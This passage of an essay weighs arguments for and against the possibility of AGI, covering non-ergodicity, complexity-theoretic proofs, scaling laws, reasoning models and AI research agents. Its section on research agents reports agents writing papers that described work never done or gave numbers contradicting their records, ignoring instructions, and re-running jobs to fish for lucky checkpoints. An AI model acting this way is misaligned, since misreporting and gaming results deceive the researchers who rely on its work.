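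Non-ergodicity is the feature that matters most to their argument. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. One person rolling a die 6,000 times will average close to 3.5, and so will 6,000 people rolling once each. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, because what happens to one case depends on its own history.

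Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ of the original amount. That is a loss of about 5% a round, since $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$.

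The gap grows over time. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players would be ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what is likely to happen to any one player.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no sample of past human behaviour, however large, is adequate training data. Training reduces a model's average error on past cases, which guarantees good performance in the future only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same mixture of situations in the same proportions. But people keep creating new situations, and each conversation changes what the speakers want to say next.

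The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so being non-ergodic does not by itself make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, whose behaviour lacks such regular patterns. Their case therefore depends on showing that brains and their surroundings are too irregular for any useful model, which is much harder than showing that they are non-ergodic.

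A model may still succeed without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't cope with material absent from their training, and that tests with constantly renewed data would show this. GPT-6 Astra had by then nearly completed the private ARC-AGI-3 games, which ARC Prize had designed to be unlike the public ones. This is evidence against the broad form of the prediction, but weaker evidence about the environments that concern Landgrebe and Smith most, because the games have fixed rules and involve no chance.

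### Their answer to the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the argument from physics. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that physics has adequate models only of artificial or highly idealised situations. This is a fair reason not to treat the principle as certain, but it isn't evidence that the principle is false.

They also object that nobody can measure everything needed to simulate a brain in full physical detail. The simulation would need the brain's Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes, and the initial state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles. It would also have to include the brain's surroundings, because the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them.

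That is a strong objection to copying a living person atom by atom. However, the argument from physics was only meant to show that nothing in principle prevents a computer from being intelligent, and Landgrebe and Smith say that simulation in principle is compatible with their view. They conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI. To draw that conclusion from the difficulty of measuring $10^{26}$ particles, they have to show that every other route to intelligence needs an equally unobtainable model.

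Their last answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. But the original brain can't predict one either. If a simulated engineer designed bridges and learned new software as well as the real one, it would be odd to say the simulation wasn't generally intelligent just because it couldn't forecast the stock market.

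### Acting well without predicting

Simon thinks that Landgrebe and Smith confuse copying a particular system with making a new system of the same type. Meteorologists may never predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Uploading somebody's mind might require a model of that particular person, but AGI requires only a new system with human-level intelligence, which needn't be as complex as a human.

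Landgrebe and Smith also claim that people cope with complex surroundings in a way that machines can't. Simon asks what "cope" means here. People don't manage hurricanes and market crashes very well, and their best tools for managing hurricanes are probably imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for coping, a machine can use them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either.

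Peters's gamble shows that someone can act well without being able to predict. Suppose players may stake part of their wealth instead of all of it. If a player always stakes a quarter, their wealth grows by 12.5% after a win and shrinks by 10% after a loss. A win and a loss together multiply it by $1.125 \times 0.9 = 1.0125$, so the player slowly gets richer without knowing how the next toss will land.

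Real life doesn't come with known odds, and Landgrebe and Smith would say this supports their argument. They define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to a new situation without preparation, and they hold that the brain does this without a mathematical model of the situation. A computer can only carry out mathematics. But a program doesn't need equations for every situation if it has a procedure that produces a sensible response often enough, including a way to detect mistakes and try something else. Whether such a procedure exists for the full range of human situations is still an open question, which non-ergodicity doesn't settle.

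Rapaport makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which Landgrebe and Smith say need the sort of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that reliability, and that a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind.

Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for perfection. They say that nobody can model even a parrot's response to a new problem at any useful level of accuracy. Rapaport's other objection applies to this version too. The claim that there can be no way to model such systems needs a proof, and the lack of a known way in present mathematics does not provide one. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing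 assumed that there was such a program and derived a contradiction, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. The book does cite physicists such as Richard Feynman who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible, but nobody in a hunter-gatherer society could have imagined calculus, which was later invented.

Simon suspects that people usually find good enough approximations when they try hard enough, and cites NASA's recent missions to asteroids. Those are among the easier cases, since an asteroid's path depends mostly on gravity. Simon's examples from computing are better. Training a neural network is non-ergodic, because where the network ends up can depend on where it started, and the process can be close to chaotic. If intelligence requires complexity, computers may be able to provide it.

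### A proof that learning takes too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant much more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and claim to have a mathematical proof that engineers cannot find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

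The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each situation $s$ is a string of $n$ ones and zeros, and each behaviour is also a string of ones and zeros, though its length may differ. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the subset that a human might show in situation $s$.

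Dr. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no larger than some limit $K$, for which

$$p_A \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, the fraction is 1%.

The term $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is $1/n^2$, a score of 1.01% is enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her probability of success isn't negligible in the same sense.

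Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable. Roughly, a problem is tractable if some method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. When $n$ is 100, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, and each additional bit doubles that number.

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives examples, each a string of $n$ bits with a label of 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that one of two things is true. Either some fast program below a certain size always gives the right label, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which.

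The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem of telling perfect performance from guesswork is intractable. A good secret code illustrates why this might be so. A short program with the key can read the messages perfectly, but they look random to everyone else.

Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues show how she could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

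1. She treats the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviours, and gives them to her learning method.
2. She runs the method many times and tests each resulting program on new examples.
3. She keeps the program with the best score.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of her method has a reasonable chance of producing a program that does better than guesswork, so enough runs will almost certainly produce one. If no perfect program exists, nothing the method produces can pass the test. She could therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her learning method can't exist. Like most results of this kind, theirs depends on assumptions about which problems are hard. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists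 widely believed these assumptions but had not proved them.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which make mistakes in exponentially many situations however impressive they look. They apply the same argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They think building a mind from separately learned parts wouldn't help, because any fast way of making and joining the parts would also be a fast way of making the whole. They also deny that the success of current AI counts against the theorem, and say that if a system seems very human-like, people haven't tested it critically enough.

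This last claim is hard to accept, given how low they set the standard. In the 2025 conversation study, judges usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. A program that typed random characters would almost never pass, so GPT-4.5 did far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that short conversations are simple situations, and that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But then we can't learn from the theorem at what level of complexity the failure begins, or whether people could handle situations beyond that level.

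### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a more basic fault in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but she gives it the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could be almost anything. The method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on those data, in which case there is no contradiction.

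A locksmith who claims to be able to open every lock in town quickly could be telling the truth even if nobody can quickly open every possible lock. To refute the claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that the town's locks are among the hard ones.

Guerzhoy notes that the appendix to their proof requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but the problem then is to learn any pattern that a fast process could produce, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that nobody can do this. The theorem would have no special connection with people or intelligence.

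He also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The proof doesn't use any fact about human behaviour, so the situations can be replaced with photographs and the behaviours with the names of the objects in them. It would then follow that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. An even simpler example is sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. A very simple program can do this, but the proof would imply that no machine can learn it.

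Machines can learn to recognise objects in photographs because photographs have structure. Neighbouring points usually belong to the same object, and a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left of the picture. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had designs that suited these regularities. Researchers call such a built-in preference for some patterns over others an inductive bias. Human behaviour is structured too. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and people's sentences are mostly grammatical. A method with the right biases might therefore learn human behaviour, even though no method can learn everything.

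Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and other advantages that real engineers lack. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on data that no human would produce. Making a problem easier in some ways and harder in another doesn't give a lower bound.

Van Rooij comes closest to an answer in arguing that the data in the proof aren't completely arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate them. If human thinking is a fast computation, human behaviour meets this condition. Guerzhoy responds that many things that are nothing like human behaviour also meet it, including strings of gibberish and the output of secret codes. The condition is too weak to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. *Combining Psychology With Artificial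 Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, still cites the theorem as proof that approximating human cognition by machine learning is intractable.

Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, so human behaviour might include the results of every algorithm, even those impossible to learn from examples. But learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps, and the task becomes unnatural if they don't. Neither machines nor people can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so this failure wouldn't make a machine less intelligent than people.

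Even a repaired theorem would apply to only some ways of building AGI. It would cover programs that behave like humans, while many definitions of AGI require only that a machine perform as well as humans. A chess program can fail to be human-like because it plays better moves than a human would think of. Dr. Ingenia also learns only from examples of what people do, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learning can test its own solutions.

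Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. A company that says it is inevitable would need more evidence than a record of steady improvement.

### What evolution managed without a model

Natural processes have already produced general intelligence once. In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy uses this to argue against anyone who believes both that people are purely physical and that no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible time. Since human-level language did arise on Earth, either the task is tractable, perhaps because the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second possibility isn't absurd, since only a planet where it happened would have anyone to discuss it, but Guerzhoy finds it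 harder to believe.

This is a good reply to the broadest claim by van Rooij and colleagues, that creating systems with human-level cognition is intrinsically intractable. It doesn't affect their formal theorem, because evolution didn't work by learning from examples of human behaviour. It is also a problem for Landgrebe and Smith. Evolution made brains without a mathematical model of a brain, so intelligence can arise without anyone understanding how it works. They can reply that engineers, unlike evolution, need a model to build anything reliable. But neural network developers already produce abilities they can't explain, by setting up a training process and keeping what works.

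Evolution is much less informative about what it would cost to build general intelligence. It had billions of years and a whole planet, and a process can be mathematically tractable and still take far more time and energy than any company could pay for.

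## Are current methods missing something essential?

Even if AGI is possible in principle, current methods might be unable to produce it. The most optimistic view, the scaling hypothesis, is that these methods mainly need more computing power, more data and larger networks. Its critics name specific abilities that they think scaling will never produce.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of 1/2, its loss on that word is 1 bit, and if it gave a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. The overall loss is the average over a large body of text that the model hasn't seen. A scaling law is an equation that relates this average to the resources used in training.

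Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted such equations to models of very different sizes. For a model with $N$ parameters and plenty of data, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that depends on how the text is divided into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. The exponent for computation was 0.05, so ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. These are poor returns, but very regular ones. Some of the trends held over a ten-million-fold range, and the network's shape hardly mattered, so developers could estimate the result of an expensive training run from cheap ones.

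*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used more than 400 models to revise the earlier estimate of the best balance between parameters and data. Under the new equations, a model trained with a hundred times as much computation should use ten times as much text, compared with only about 3.5 times under Kaplan and colleagues' equations. A model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one with 280 billion that had used the same amount of computation, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local fit to experiments, whose slope may change, not as a universal theorem.

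### From prediction to general ability

A scaling law relates resources to loss, so anyone who expects AGI from scaling also has to connect loss to ability. The essayist Gwern did this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. A model that guesses text at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

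The remaining gains in text prediction are tiny but require much more understanding. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person saves less than 0.02 bits per character of text. Predicting that ice cream in a freezer will "freeze" rather than "melt" takes some knowledge of the physical world. People's prediction error is about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argued that a model that predicted every text as well as a person would need whatever understanding the person uses.

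Gwern distinguishes strong and weak versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, developers need only a simple design that scales, and ever larger networks will develop sophisticated behaviour because it is the easiest way to predict the data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind at the time, researchers must first invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind, and can then enlarge each part.

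Gwern had long doubted that the strong version would work in practice, because training might need more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples without being trained specifically to do so. But Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted when this would happen, or who could say what the next fall in loss would bring.

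The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't, and would stay weak at abstract reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can do mathematics far beyond anything GPT-3 could do, but OpenAI didn't achieve this only by making GPT-3 bigger.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Reasoning models gave developers two new ways to use more computing power, by doing more of this training and by having the model write out more working for each question.

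The amounts grew quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. They also looked for a scaling law. Their measure was the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

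$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount $C$ of computation, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation that achieves half the possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose $R_0$ is 20%, $A$ is 60%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 hours of chip time. The pass rate reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000, so the first tripling of computation adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 6.

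Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run and closely predicted the second half. They also found that changing the method could raise the ceiling, which went from 52% to 61% when the network's last layer was calculated more precisely. A flattening curve may therefore show only that one method has reached its limit, and engineers can sometimes find a better one. Khatri's team mostly used mathematics problems, though, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary environments. One difficulty is that an agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from, so the data change as it learns.

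Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but given a thousand attempts at each problem, it could solve both before training and only one afterward.

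Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found this pattern often, especially in mathematics. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before training and another 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers about 72% of the time. On one planning task that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate both with one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and with 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

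### Three claims that people run together

Critics of current methods make three claims that need different evidence:

- Scaling alone will not suffice, so developers need something besides more computation, data and parameters.
- Neural networks will not suffice, however developers train them, without a different kind of component.
- Current research will not find what is missing.

The success of reasoning models supports the claim about scaling, because developers had to add a new kind of training. It counts against the claim about neural networks, because a reasoning model is still a neural network. The claim about research is a forecast of what people will discover, so a gap in today's models can't establish it. The attempted impossibility proofs by Landgrebe and Smith and by van Rooij and colleagues don't establish it either.

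In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make only the claim about scaling. They think language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have exact concepts and rules. For other fields, they would write down the concepts and their relations and use them to generate training material for small specialist models. These specialists, and the model coordinating them, would still be neural networks. Given a question about a new drug, the coordinating model would send the legal part to one specialist and the biochemistry to another.

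*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) goes further and lists 23 requirements drawn from computing, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that they belong to different levels of description, so no single advance in design can meet them all. That doesn't follow, because one advance might meet requirements at several levels, just as the same education can prepare a student for exams in both law and biochemistry.

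Whether a remedy counts as "the same method" depends on how broadly one describes the method. If the method is predicting text with ever larger networks, developers abandoned it when they began to rely on reinforcement learning. If it is training large neural networks and putting useful software around them, nearly every remedy tried so far extends it.

### Reasoning on unfamiliar problems

Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks recognise patterns and fail when a problem differs too much from their training examples. Bakshi cites a 2019 book by Marcus and Ernest Davis for the view that statistical pattern recognition can't combine familiar ideas in new ways as robustly as people do. Marcus's remedy is to add explicit symbols and rules, so his objection applies to larger neural networks too.

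In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known evidence for this view, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen.

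The Apple researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without writing out long reasoning first. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest neither kind solved any. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too difficult for them.

A reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), soon followed. It argued that the test confused reasoning with typing, because a model might be able to solve the fifteen-disk puzzle but not have room to print all 32,767 moves. In preliminary tests, models solved the puzzle when asked for a program that would print the moves. The reply also pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, in which several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about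 who may be left with whom, had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes the same problem.

These objections are right about the longest puzzles and the impossible ones, but they don't explain every failure. One model that Apple tested could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but not a River Crossing puzzle of 11. According to the reply, even a short solution may be hard to find. That is true, but a model that can't find 11 moves is failing at reasoning, and the work of writing out the moves doesn't explain it.

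By late 2026, it is no longer plausible to describe the leading models as generally unable to reason about unfamiliar problems. Astra nearly completed both the hardest tier of FrontierMath and the private ARC-AGI-3 games. Belova and colleagues' narrower criticism is harder to dismiss, because training on mathematics doesn't reliably improve reasoning in other areas. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, one model improved on many other kinds of task while the other got worse.

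Part of the remedy was to let models write programs, which consist of explicit symbols and rules. Marcus can fairly say that symbols turned out to matter, but engineers didn't have to build the rules into the network, because it had learned to write them.

### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them predict the results of an action. Text leaves out much of what everyone learns by looking and touching. People rarely write, for example, that a cup slides when pushed gently near the bottom but tips over when pushed near the top.

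LeCun supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in around $10^{14}$ bytes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person more than a thousand lifetimes to read. The comparison overstates how much the child learns from sight, because each moment looks almost the same as the one before. People born blind also acquire general intelligence with far less data, although they still learn by moving and touching.

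Humans don't seem to do all their thinking in words. Musser notes that people who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't separate. His reply answers the suggestion that a system built on language can't reason, but not the worry that it has learned too little about physical objects such as cups.

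LeCun's alternative is still a neural network. It learns from video by predicting a simplified description of what will happen next, rather than every pixel of the next image. For a video of a street, the description can leave out the flutter of each leaf, which is unpredictable and unimportant, and still include the path of an approaching car. LeCun therefore agrees that scaling language models won't suffice, but he thinks neural networks can.

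Language models can form some kinds of world model without LeCun's design, since Astra built working models of the ARC-AGI-3 games by experimenting. But those games are small grids with fixed rules. Khoja and Hiscott reported a test closer to LeCun's concern, in which the best models of 2025 did little better than chance at spotting impossible events in video. Training on video and robots' experience might close this gap. That would change the data a lot but not necessarily the basic method, unless LeCun is right that predicting words or images in full detail is the wrong task.

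### Learning after release

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, called language models a dead end in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that they learn what people would say, whereas animals learn throughout their lives from what happens when they act. Yet people often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of scaling, because it argues that general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

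Patel had made a more practical complaint that June. A new employee becomes useful over months by absorbing corrections and noticing small failures, but a language model starts each session with the same parameters. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Patel has since come to expect much faster progress.

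Notes work better for some skills than for others. An agent can record that a customer wants invoices in euros and follow the note perfectly a year later. It is much harder to write down how to tell when that customer is annoyed. Notes can hold more than simple facts, as shown by the offline ARC-AGI-3 contest entry that saved its rules and programs in files, though the games it had to learn had exact rules.

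Developers could instead keep adjusting the parameters after release, but learning one task can make a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cheng and colleagues observed this when they trained two models to imitate worked solutions in mathematics. One of them got worse at every other kind of task they tested. Reinforcement learning caused smaller losses. A model that learned from each of its users might get worse at helping one person with chemistry as it learned to do another's accounts.

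Memory tools have narrowed the gap, but continual learning in the parameters remains difficult. Whether the tools can close the gap completely is partly a practical question. If an agent with notes improved as much over six months as a new employee does, Patel's complaint would no longer apply. Sutton's objection is about the source of learning. Notes that an agent made from the results of its own actions might answer it, but notes copied from a manual wouldn't.

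### Learning from little data

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while developers train leading models on more than ten trillion. Joscha Bach concludes that today's machines don't learn well enough to be truly intelligent. Musser reports that Bach also objects to the vast computing power they use for even the simplest query.

Scaling helps a little with this. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer examples. But they also estimated that the best use of extra computation needs little extra text, which the Chinchilla paper showed was too optimistic. If developers follow the Chinchilla recipe, the text they need grows much faster, and Gwern's worry about running out of text becomes more serious.

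The comparison with a child covers only how language models learn during training. Training takes trillions of words, but a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 did. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person. Training might also be compared to evolution, which has already shaped a baby's brain by birth. That analogy has limits, because models get vocabulary and knowledge of chemistry from training, and evolution didn't give people either.

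Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text, because the model produces its own attempts and a program grades them. But the model still needs many attempts to learn. Khatri and colleagues' model wrote 16 answers to each problem in a batch and went through the set of problems several times. By Bach's standard, the gap in training is still wide, and no harness can close it. This gap counts against a model under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but not under definitions based on output.

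### Judgement without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's output. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but nobody has a program that can tell whether a research question is worth a year's work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones.

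Kapoor and colleagues also regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. If AI finds promising drugs faster, for example, the drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out how to make the trials faster, whereas some people expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and others treat existing institutions as fixed. They also favour many kinds of defence against AI's risks, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, had already argued for treating AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, and not as a separate species.

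They accept that current research may eventually cross the chasm. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test it regularly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presented their first results and introduced the "shadow evaluation", in which an AI agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's human authors grade its work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders know the question better than ordinary reviewers would.

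Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two papers. One was about how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was about how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). For each, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

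The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They left more than half of their model budget unspent and ignored explicit instructions about the paper's length. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Other problems were worse than a lack of originality, as the personality paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 out of 4 for clarity. Goertzel, who complained to Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark, may therefore be missing much of what stops agents from doing good research.

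Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Scientists at US national laboratories each proposed a follow-up to their own research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

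Agents also fail at hard research with a clear score, so checkability can't be the whole explanation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe a test in which agents had to invent a better method for training a model, and were compared with a method from a recent human paper. After an adjustment for speed, the best agent that hadn't seen the paper achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Another agent, Claude Fable 5, repeated nearly identical runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", hoping for a lucky result. Newer models that had probably read the paper in training, including Astra, still didn't match the human method's gain, so agents had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

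OpenAI's own figures also don't split neatly between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models, even though code is usually easier to check than research. The length of a task and the number of ways it can go wrong probably matter too.

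A better harness might fix some of these faults. One expert quoted by Huxiu thought the agent in the shadow evaluations had too few guardrails, and software could enforce a page limit or a minimum time for exploration. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. Both models are older than Astra, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast.

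New training is the more promising remedy, if developers can find a score to train on. The method needs many thousands of attempts, so having experts spend days grading each one would be far too slow. Welleck's lists of conditions could make grading faster, because a scientist would write a list once and an AI grader could then check each paper against it. Developers could then use the present method for more open-ended work. But this grading would also reward papers that only appear to meet the conditions, which Welleck's agents were already producing.

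## What the record of progress and forecasts shows

We can also judge current methods by how fast they have improved and how well people predicted this improvement. The fastest gains have been in mathematics.

### From test problems to open problems

When the research group Epoch AI added a fourth and hardest tier to FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported this in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The problems are extremely difficult, but each has a definite answer that somebody already knows, whereas research mathematicians mostly work on questions that nobody has answered.

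AI systems soon answered many of those too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation.

One result that took much longer concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood cases, they all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded them only from a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip until OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. According to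 djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, then proved the hypothesis itself on 20 November. By djbinder's count, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, though one might expect them to make up most of the results because a fast machine can search through a great many cases. Djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, and a slightly higher one, about a quarter, among human results of the past decade.

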